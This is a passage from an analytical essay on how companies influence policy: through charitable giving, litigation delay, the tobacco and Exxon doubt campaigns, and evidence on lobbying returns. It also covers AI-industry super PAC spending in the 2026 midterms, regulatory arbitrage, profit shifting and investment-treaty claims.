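Companies can also use charity to please legislators. A member of Congress gets some of the credit when a local charity does well, especially if the member helped to set it up. The main evidence in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) is that a company's foundation gave more to charities in a member's district when the member's committees covered more of the issues the company lobbied on. When the member left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. A charity was also more than four times as likely to receive a grant if a politician sat on its board, after controlling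 for its state, size and field of work.

To estimate how much corporate charitable giving is political, the study compares it with donations from companies' political action committees, which it assumes are entirely political. When the number of shared issues rises by 10 per cent, the committees' donations rise by about 6.4 per cent and the foundations' grants by 0.4 per cent. If the political part of charitable giving responds as strongly as the committees' donations and the rest does not respond at all, the political part is 0.040 ÷ 0.637, or 6.3 per cent of the total.

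American companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014. A political share of 6.3 per cent would come to about $1.13 billion, roughly 2.5 times what their political action committees gave to candidates in a year. This estimate assumes that a committee seat raises the value of a political donation and a charitable grant equally. If it raises the value of the donation twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6 per cent. Politically motivated grants may still do good, but voters can't easily see this kind of influence, and taxpayers subsidise it.

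### Lawsuits and delay

A company that fails to change a rule can challenge it in court, and it can prepare that challenge while the rule is still a proposal. American courts require an agency to respond adequately to every well-supported criticism of a proposed rule, so a company can submit hundreds of pages of objections and later argue that the agency failed to deal with one of them. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research finding that well-funded groups submit massive comments that seem designed for this purpose. The agency can spend months replying or concede some points in advance.

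The threat of a lawsuit is also one-sided. Pierce explains that a firm can always sue over a rule that would cost it money, while courts often refuse to hear people who would have benefited from a rule the agency decided not to issue. An official who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has more reason to worry about the firm than about those people.

Agencies do not simply accept what commenters say, though. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, which covers some of the most prominent federal rules, found that agencies agreed with 29 per cent of comments about economics and only 14 per cent of those about law. But the legal comments drew the longest replies, so they took up officials' time even when they failed to persuade.

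Companies can benefit from suing to delay a rule even when they expect to lose. If a rule would cost an industry $5 billion a year, an unsuccessful lawsuit that postpones it by one year still saves the industry $5 billion minus legal fees. Some lawsuits also succeed. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration issued rules to keep cigarettes away from minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco. Most of the rules took effect only in 2010, more than a decade after they were issued, once Congress had given the agency that authority.

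Agencies can also cause delay by leaving rules unfinished. Libgober and Carpenter noted in 2024, fourteen years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, that agencies had still not finished the rules for some of its most important parts, including those on executive pay. The missing rules do not show how much of the delay the banks caused.

### The cigarette companies' campaign of doubt

Companies can also appeal to the public. Most people cannot judge scientific evidence, so they look at whether the experts agree. A company selling something dangerous therefore only has to make people believe that scientists are still arguing, not that the product is safe. A new law will then seem premature, and politicians will feel little pressure to pass one.

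The American cigarette companies did this for decades, and used most of the other channels as well. By the early 1950s, several studies had found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to have smoked heavily. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the link. Later that year, scientists reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice had caused tumours, and newspapers covered the result widely.

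In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said that experiments on mice linking smoking to cancer were not conclusive, and that they believed their products did not injure health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into how smoking affects it.

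To do this, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave grants to scientists at respected universities, and many of them did good work. But much of the money went to general research on how cancer develops, which was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused it. The industry's lawyers chose some of the other projects, hoping to get evidence and witnesses for court cases. Whatever its findings, the research programme let the companies tell journalists and legislators that scientists were still looking into the matter.

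In private, people in the industry were much less doubtful. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories, including company laboratories, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. A Brown & Williamson document from 1969 described the strategy as "Doubt is our product." In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, told the group's president that the industry had been creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

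The companies used the same method on second-hand smoke in the 1980s and 1990s. In a 1998 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tested its effect on published science. They found 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, of which 39 concluded that it was not harmful. Authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39. None of the other factors tested, which were a review's quality, its date and whether it was peer reviewed, explained its conclusion. The study can't show whether the money changed these authors' opinions or went to people who already held them. Either way, an official reading the reviews would have got the same misleading impression of disagreement.

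In 1964, ten years after the Frank Statement, the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Cigarette packets carried a mild health warning from 1966, but no federal agency had broad powers over cigarettes until 2009. The companies' campaign cannot explain all of this delay, because tobacco farming states also had powerful members of Congress, governments liked the tax revenue, and tens of millions of voters smoked. Annual cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose to a peak of more than 4,300 in 1963. This rise is what one would expect if the campaign reassured smokers, but the companies were also advertising new filter cigarettes, which many smokers assumed were safer.

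### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon is the usual comparison. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what later happened. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the test, and independent researchers' projections were no better. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

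Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what ExxonMobil wrote for different readers. About 80 per cent of its internal documents and scientific papers that took a position acknowledged that people were warming the climate. Only 12 per cent of its paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did so, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that Mobil had published many of the opinion pieces before the two companies merged in 1999, while Exxon had done most of the research. The researchers then analysed the companies separately and maintained that each had misled the public.

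Exxon hid less than the cigarette companies did, since its scientists published much of their work in academic journals. Critics accuse the company of using advertising to tell the public something different from what its researchers had concluded. The scientists' climate projections are good evidence of what they knew, but they do not measure how far the advertising delayed climate policy.

### What internal documents can prove

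Statistics on comments, grants and revenue can show a pattern across thousands of cases, but they provide little evidence of intention. Bertrand and colleagues could not tell from their data whether a charity had sold its opinion or already held it. Internal documents sometimes reveal a company's intentions. They quote a Monsanto executive who wrote, when the company was paying outside groups to defend its weedkiller Roundup, that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the information's credibility. Documents can also show what a company knew on a particular date, which matters a great deal in court. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on the tobacco companies' own papers when she ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public.

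Internal documents are better evidence of what a firm intended than of whether its campaign worked. Panzer praised the tobacco industry's strategy as brilliant, but he was a public relations man writing to his boss. One employee's memo also may not represent what a company's leaders believed.

The famous cases also can't tell us how often companies behave like this. Journalists found some of the Exxon documents in archives, but most of the tobacco papers became public because of lawsuits and a leak. Courts open a company's files only when somebody sues, gets past the early attempts to dismiss the case, and refuses a settlement that would keep the papers secret. This is most likely when a product has injured many people and the company has a lot of money. The plaintiffs' lawyers then pick out the worst pages. Such archives rarely include companies that discovered a danger and quietly withdrew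 the product, but they also rarely include companies that deceived the public and were never sued. Since the tobacco cases, companies have also had more reason not to write down awkward conclusions. To measure how common deception is, researchers would need the files of randomly chosen companies, and few companies would agree to hand them over.

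## Does political spending get firms what they want?

By the late 2010s, organisations in the United States were spending between $3 billion and $3.5 billion a year on federal lobbying (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*). Political scientists who compare winners with losers in policy disputes often find that the richer side does no better than the poorer one, while economists who estimate what lobbying is worth to a company often find high returns. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because lobbying can be profitable even if it has only a very small chance of changing a very expensive rule.

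### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

Journalists mostly write about lobbying when it has worked spectacularly, and political scientists have tended to study famous bills. To learn how lobbying usually turns out, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose issues at random for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled organisations from the reports that American lobbying organisations must file, giving more weight to those that lobbied more, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees that social workers could claim for treating patients in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

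About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in their success.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, shows how the comparison worked. The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into one side, added up each side's resources and counted how often the side with more won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won on 47 per cent. For the other resources, including members, former officials and allies in government, the side with more won on 45 to 56 per cent of issues. None of these figures was statistically distinguishable from 50 per cent.

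Phone companies failed to get a federal telephone tax abolished, even though their campaign seemed to have every advantage. Congress had introduced the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War, and a century later customers still paid 3 per cent on their bills. Nearly 100 business, consumer and citizen groups joined the companies' campaign. The coalition hired a former White House counsel and faced no organised opposition, and in May 2000 the House passed its bill with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and the session ended before the bill could become law. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

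Leech and colleagues think money has so little visible effect partly because it attracts opposition. When one side looks as if it might win, its rivals bring in their own lobbyists and allies. Rich and poor organisations also work together. The phone companies paid for the whole campaign against the tax, while consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans made it look more sympathetic. Since everyone on a side wins or loses together, an organisation's own wealth is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed.

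The study is good evidence against the idea that companies can simply buy laws, but it does not rule out a moderate advantage for the richer side. The comparison of lobbying budgets covered only 64 issues, so its result of 52 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 64 per cent. The figure of under 5 per cent is also compatible with such an advantage. If the richer side won 60 per cent of contests and the poorer side 40 per cent, wealth would account for just 4 per cent of the variation in success on the usual statistical measure.

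The comparison of sides also had to leave out 17 issues that nobody was fighting over, and business may do best on issues like these. In an article for Good Authority, Marie Hojnacki and three co-authors report from a further analysis of the 98 issues that business groups and citizen groups succeeded equally often when they faced opposition. Without opposition, business groups often got what they wanted, such as money for army helicopters, while officials usually ignored citizen groups. Business groups can also afford to pursue many minor issues at once, while a citizen group has to save its money for the biggest fights.

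Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The published abstract does not give answers.

### Small effects on very large sums

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied every energy policy that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. She tracked individual policies because legislators often move a clause from one bill to another. For example, a solar energy tax credit failed as part of an energy bill but later became law in the bank bailout. Of the 538 policies she identified, 45 became law.

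Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Across all 538 policies, that adds up to about a quarter of one policy. Opposing lobbyists cancelled out about a fifth of each other's direct effect, so lobbying would have had little effect even without opposition. An unopposed group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 percentage points.

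She nevertheless estimated the average return on lobbying at 137 to 152 per cent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to the group lobbying on it. Raising the chance of gaining $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million on average, twice the $3 million it would cost.

Bombardini and Trebbi admire the study but suspect that its model is wrong somewhere, since the effect of lobbying looks too small and the value of a policy too large. Kang's results also cannot show that companies lobby sensibly, because her model assumes that they do. Companies disclose only their total lobbying budgets, so she had to infer what they spent on each policy by assuming that they kept spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself.

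The same logic applies to a company resisting a limit. Suppose a new rule would cost a firm $2 billion, and a $10 million campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign would save the firm an expected $20 million (1 per cent of $2 billion). If the firm ran 100 such campaigns against 100 such rules, it would spend $1 billion and could expect to save $2 billion by stopping one rule that would otherwise have passed, while the other 99 campaigns would change nothing.

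If such rules pass 40 per cent of the time without the campaign and 39 per cent with it, a study would need about 75,000 rules, half of them with a campaign, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A sample of 98 issues could not reveal an effect this small, even though the firm doubles its money.

Other studies report far higher returns. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) examined a 2004 American law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5 per cent instead of 35 per cent. They found that companies that lobbied saved more than $220 in tax for every $1 they had spent on lobbying.

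This calculation attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, although Congress might have passed something similar anyway. It is also based on a campaign that succeeded. If the lobbying raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected return was about $2.20 per dollar, almost the same as in the invented example. Nobody knows the true figure, but the $220 reflects how valuable the tax break was more than how well lobbying works.

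If political money earned anything like $220 per dollar, companies should spend far more than they do. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder made this puzzle famous in 2003 when they asked why there was so little money in American politics. Bombardini and Trebbi illustrate it with farm subsidies, which came to $22 billion in 2000, while agribusiness gave less than $3.7 million to election campaigns in that electoral cycle, or about one dollar for every $6,000 of subsidy.

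Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most campaign donations do not buy policies, and that people donate for much the same reasons they take part in politics in other ways. Bombardini and Trebbi add that an industry can also offer votes. In earlier work they estimated that winning a vote through campaign spending costs a politician between $200 and $400. About 4 million voters had a connection to farming, and at $400 each their support was worth $1.6 billion. Counting this as part of the price reduces the return to less than $14 per dollar. A large employer may therefore have a lot of influence even if it donates very little.

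Lobbying also has an entry cost, which may explain why some companies start to lobby only after a merger. Bombardini and Trebbi cite work by Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim, who found that only 766 of 7,646 American public companies lobbied in 2017, and that these had almost four times the sales of the rest. Huneeus and Kim also estimated that a 10 per cent increase in a company's lobbying raises its revenue by 3 per cent. That would be an excellent investment for a large company with an established Washington office, but a small company might never recover the cost of setting one up.

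### Whose preferences become law

Another way to look for influence is to check whose wishes government policy follows, regardless of spending. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in 2014, using 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. They compared each proposal's outcome with the views of typical and affluent citizens and the positions of major interest groups. According to the summary quoted in Vote Earth Now's *Study*, economic elites and organised business had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four fifths supported.

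Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class wanted the same thing on about 90 per cent of the proposals Gilens and Page had studied. Where they differed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Gilens and Page could reply that a public that wins mainly when the affluent agree with it has little power of its own. Even so, a six-point lead is a much weaker result than newspapers suggested when they reported that America was an oligarchy.

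The study is only indirect evidence about companies, because affluent survey respondents are not firms and the researchers counted which interest groups took a position, not what they spent. Its more useful finding is that even changes most affluent people supported failed more often than they succeeded.

### Why stopping a law is easier than passing one

People defending existing policy have a "status quo advantage" over people seeking change, because a new law must pass many stages and its opponents can stop it at any of them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success, and a better one than money.

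Suppose a bill has to pass a committee and a full vote in the House, then a committee and a full vote in the Senate, and then get the president's signature. If it has an 80 per cent chance at each of these five stages, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Supporters who make one stage certain raise this only to 41 per cent. Opponents who halve the bill's chance at one stage cut its overall chance to 16 per cent, and if they persuade one committee chair never to hold a vote, it falls to zero.

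Most bills die early. More than 70 per cent of the energy policies in Kang's study never reached the floor of either chamber. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate.

This helps companies because they more often resist change than ask for it. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) makes this point about a study of major American policy changes, which could not count the changes that business had prevented. The 2009 fight over a climate bill fits the same pattern. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than that by companies that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

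It also means that much of what companies win produces no visible change. Bombardini and Trebbi note that a company that wants to keep a tax exemption or avoid a safety rule succeeds when the law stays the same. An observer who sees Congress do nothing may not connect that to lobbying. Leech and colleagues add that existing policy reflects the lobbying of earlier decades, so two sides that look evenly matched today may be fighting over a policy that one of them won years ago.

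Whoever defends existing law has the advantage, and that is not always a company. The phone companies failed to repeal their tax because their opponents had this advantage. It also protects a limit once the limit has become law. AI developers both benefit from the advantage and face it. There are few federal rules specific to AI, so a developer that opposes federal regulation needs only to block bills. But a developer that wants Congress to override existing state laws needs to pass a bill, which its opponents can try to block at every stage.

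The advantage does not last for ever, either. The Progressive Policy Institute's review of the Baumgartner book describes long periods of stalemate followed by sudden change, and notes that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than earlier in the study. Nobody can predict when policy will change, so organisations that can afford to keep lobbying through the stalemate are better placed when it does. Large companies can usually afford this more easily than citizen groups.

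### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Lobbyists try to persuade legislators already in office, but a company or its executives can also try to change who gets elected. Two networks of super PACs did this over AI regulation in the American midterm elections of November 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, so much of its spending goes to advertising.

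Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. A linked group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. But a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

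Leading the Future's candidates won far more often than Public First's. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit says that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won (85 per cent). Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won (59 per cent). Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates, including a close Senate contest in Mississippi, were still undecided when the report appeared, so its final win rate may differ slightly.

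Other reports give quite different totals. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a figure from an independent tracker of technology money, and *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) gives a figure for primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
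| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | UA.News |

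The first two figures add up to $117 million, well above the tracker's $79 million. The tracker counts only money spent on House and Senate races, so the two figures probably include spending it leaves out, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. Public First's figure is self-reported and may count things that the others do not.

The networks announced even larger amounts. Leading the Future claimed $140 million in commitments but finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the difference may be money that donors promised but never paid. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) adds that the network has a non-profit arm, which can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

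Both networks concentrated on primaries, and the most expensive was in New York. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was far from leading a crowded field, and the attack boosted his campaign. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total a little lower, at $21.3 million. In June 2026 Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

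Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation, lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the voters chose another candidate who favoured regulation. The side opposing Bores won despite spending less, but this does not show that its advertisements worked, because Bores had started well behind. The race fits what Leech and colleagues found about lobbying, since an attack by one rich network brought in another, and much of their spending probably cancelled out.

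Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race went to a candidate who lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Some reports give smaller sums, at least one of them because it counts only one of the two committees. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", beat her in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats did well across the country that night. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost. The national swing may explain Graham's defeat better than anything the super PACs did.

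By then some donors had pulled back. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after the Bores race amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Political spending may therefore also hurt a company that depends on scarce researchers, if those researchers object to it.

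Public opinion made the spending harder to defend. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In NBC's exit poll on election day, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

It is less clear how much this affected their votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. HR NEWS reported that polls before the election suggested voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. Both can be true, because someone may call AI a major factor when asked about it and still care more about prices or healthcare. Many voters were also thinking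 of the data centre planned near their town, and opposing a data centre does not necessarily mean supporting tests of AI models.

### What win rates leave out

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the network mostly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. If each of its 48 candidates had an 85 per cent chance of winning before the network spent anything, about 41 would have won without its help. Public First's lower rate could mean that its money achieved less or that it chose harder races. A fair test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the money arrived, but this would be difficult in primaries, where polls are scarce.

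Supporting a safe candidate can still help a donor. The candidate may later take the donor's calls, and a network that mainly wants to block legislation needs only a few allies in key positions. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who said after the election that he had concerns about AI but wanted federal legislation to preserve innovation and competitiveness. He may have held those views before the group supported him. Donors look for candidates who agree with them, so a later vote in a donor's favour does not show that the donor influenced it.

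Winning candidates can also disappoint the groups that backed them. The super PAC network Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and had come out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the House candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails on AI. A super PAC has no contract with the candidates it helps, and voters may not know what it wants those candidates to do. One of the network's first advertisements, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, praised his support for American technology investment without mentioning AI directly.

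The network may have had more influence on legislators it never spent money against. A politician who has watched $8 million being spent to defeat Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. That influence would not appear in any spending record, and the threat would have cost the network nothing extra. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, believes the purpose was this kind of intimidation. Kang (2015) raises the same possibility about lobbying in an article on her energy study. She suggests that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups may keep some policies off the agenda. Her estimates could not include this effect because she counted only policies that someone had introduced.

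Legislators might also draw the opposite lesson. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Like Haworth, he is on one side of the dispute. A better test would compare how often legislators in safe and vulnerable seats introduced AI bills before and after the Bores race. If the threat worked, those in vulnerable seats should have become more cautious, unless their voters had come to care so much about AI that staying silent was riskier.

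## How does a global economy make regulation harder?

A company that loses a political fight in one country can sometimes escape the result by going abroad. It can move its activity, profits or legal residence to a place with weaker rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. It can also use an international treaty, or its own government's diplomats, against a foreign government that wants to limit it. How well each method works depends heavily on the rule.

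### Why two governments may both choose weak rules

Suppose two countries each decide whether to regulate an industry whose companies can move freely between them. The numbers below stand for how well each country does overall, counting safety, jobs and tax revenue.

| | B regulates | B stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A stays lax | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

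If B regulates, A gets 3 by regulating too, but 4 by staying lax and attracting B's companies. If B stays lax, A gets 0 by regulating and 1 by staying lax. A therefore does better by staying lax whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both stay lax and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had regulated.

The two AI companies that would not test their models voluntarily had the same problem, and a law could solve it by binding both. No legislature can bind two sovereign countries, and although they can sign an agreement, each would still gain by breaking it.

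The game assumes that the rule is worth having and that companies can escape it by moving. If the rule were foolish, competition between governments would be a useful way to get rid of it.

### Moving, and threatening to move

Economists have looked for this effect most thoroughly in polluting industries, and the evidence is mixed. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most, but for the average industry those costs accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in trade. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the wider research in 2017 and concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness (cited in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

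Some industries do move when regulation tightens. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose markedly and Mexican recycling plants produced more. The health of babies born within two miles of those plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly further away.

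Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) offer an explanation for the small average. Pollution control is a small share of most companies' costs, and many of the dirtiest industries are also among the hardest to move, because their plants are expensive and their products cost a lot to transport. A cement works, for example, usually has to be near its customers, whereas a lorry can take used batteries across a border.

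Threatening to move is much easier than moving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, and within days he said it had no plans to leave. Abiri recounts that Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas unless it dealt with AI's energy needs, and that authoritarian regimes were already courting them. Anthropic was asking for help with electricity and permits, not opposing a safety rule, but it used the same kind of pressure. As Fairfield found in Chile, such warnings work only if officials believe them, so it matters what a company could actually take with it.

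### Moving profits without moving the business

A company can move its profits to a low-tax country without moving its offices, staff or customers. For example, it might transfer a patent to a subsidiary there and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. Those payments reduce taxable profit where the company does its work and increase it where the tax is low.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates how much profit companies move in this way by comparing profits with wages, using national statistics on foreign-owned firms. Local firms in tax havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit for each dollar of wages, while foreign firms in Ireland report $8. In high-tax countries, foreign firms are slightly less profitable than local ones. The paper allows for real differences between foreign and local firms, such as how much machinery they use, and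 counts the remaining excess as shifted profit.

"The Missing Profits of Nations" estimates that multinational companies shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015, or about $616 billion. American companies shifted more than half of theirs, and other companies about a quarter. High-tax EU countries lost about 20 per cent of their domestic corporate profits. A separate method, based on cross-border payments for services and interest, gave similar totals.

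The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an earlier version of the study confused legitimate competition between developed countries with tax evasion through rogue ones. This objection is about how to judge the shifting, and it doesn't explain the $8 for each dollar of wages.

Tørsløv and colleagues also report that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018, and name competition between countries as one reason. The two-country game predicts such a fall, although governments also had other reasons to cut taxes.

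In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies. If a low-tax country does not charge the minimum, the parent company's country can collect the difference. If the parent company's country does not collect it, other countries where the company operates can.

Suppose a subsidiary books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. That country collects $5 million and, ignoring some deductions, the parent's country collects another $10 million to bring the total to 15 per cent. The company pays $15 million either way, so the low rate no longer attracts it. The low-tax country would do better to charge 15 per cent and collect the full $15 million itself. Each country therefore has a reason to raise a low rate even if it doesn't trust the others to do the same.

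### Suing a state under an investment treaty

Many treaties promise foreign investors fair treatment and let them bring claims against a state before a panel of arbitrators, outside the national courts. The arbitrators usually cannot strike down a law, but they can order the state to pay compensation.

The tobacco company Philip Morris used such treaties against two countries. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of a cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand. In 2010 the company brought a claim under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The arbitrators rejected it in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

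Australia passed a law in 2011 that removed logos and brand colours from cigarette packets. Philip Morris attempted regulatory arbitrage through legal residence by challenging the law under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Its Hong Kong company had acquired the Australian business only that year, after the government announced the policy. In December 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the claim because the company had reorganised to use the treaty.

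Philip Morris lost both cases, but the cases seem to have delayed plain packaging in at least one other country. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain packets but would wait to see how the legal challenges to Australia turned out. Its parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after the Australian decision. Britain and Ireland did not wait, and approved plain packets in 2015.

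Poorer countries are probably more vulnerable to legal threats from large firms. Philip Morris's annual sales, including excise taxes, were larger than Uruguay's economy, and Uruguay defended its tobacco rules with help from the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg's foundation. Nobody knows how many health ministries dropped similar rules after a legal threat.

This route is harder for American AI developers to use in Europe. The United States has no general investment treaty with the European Union, although it has older treaties with several eastern member states. A developer could try to sue through a subsidiary in a third country, but the Australian case suggests it would have to set up that subsidiary before a dispute was foreseeable.

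### When a company's own government takes its side

A government can impose tariffs, end treaties and raise taxes on foreign firms, so its support can be worth more to a company than the company's own lobbying. Multinational companies vigorously opposed the global minimum tax, for example, complaining that compliance cost them far more than the tax itself. Early in 2025 the Trump administration demanded an exemption for American companies, and senior Republicans in Congress threatened retaliation against foreign ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

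The G7 group of rich countries accepted the idea in June 2025. In January 2026 the OECD, which hosts the tax negotiations, announced that all 147 countries and jurisdictions in the talks (OECD, 2025) had agreed to it. Under the agreement, other countries may no longer top up the tax that American-based groups pay on profits booked elsewhere. A country can still charge the 15 per cent on profits booked within its own borders, including those of American companies. The official reason for the exemption, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains, is that existing American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. When the agreement came out, the United States was the only country listed as qualifying.

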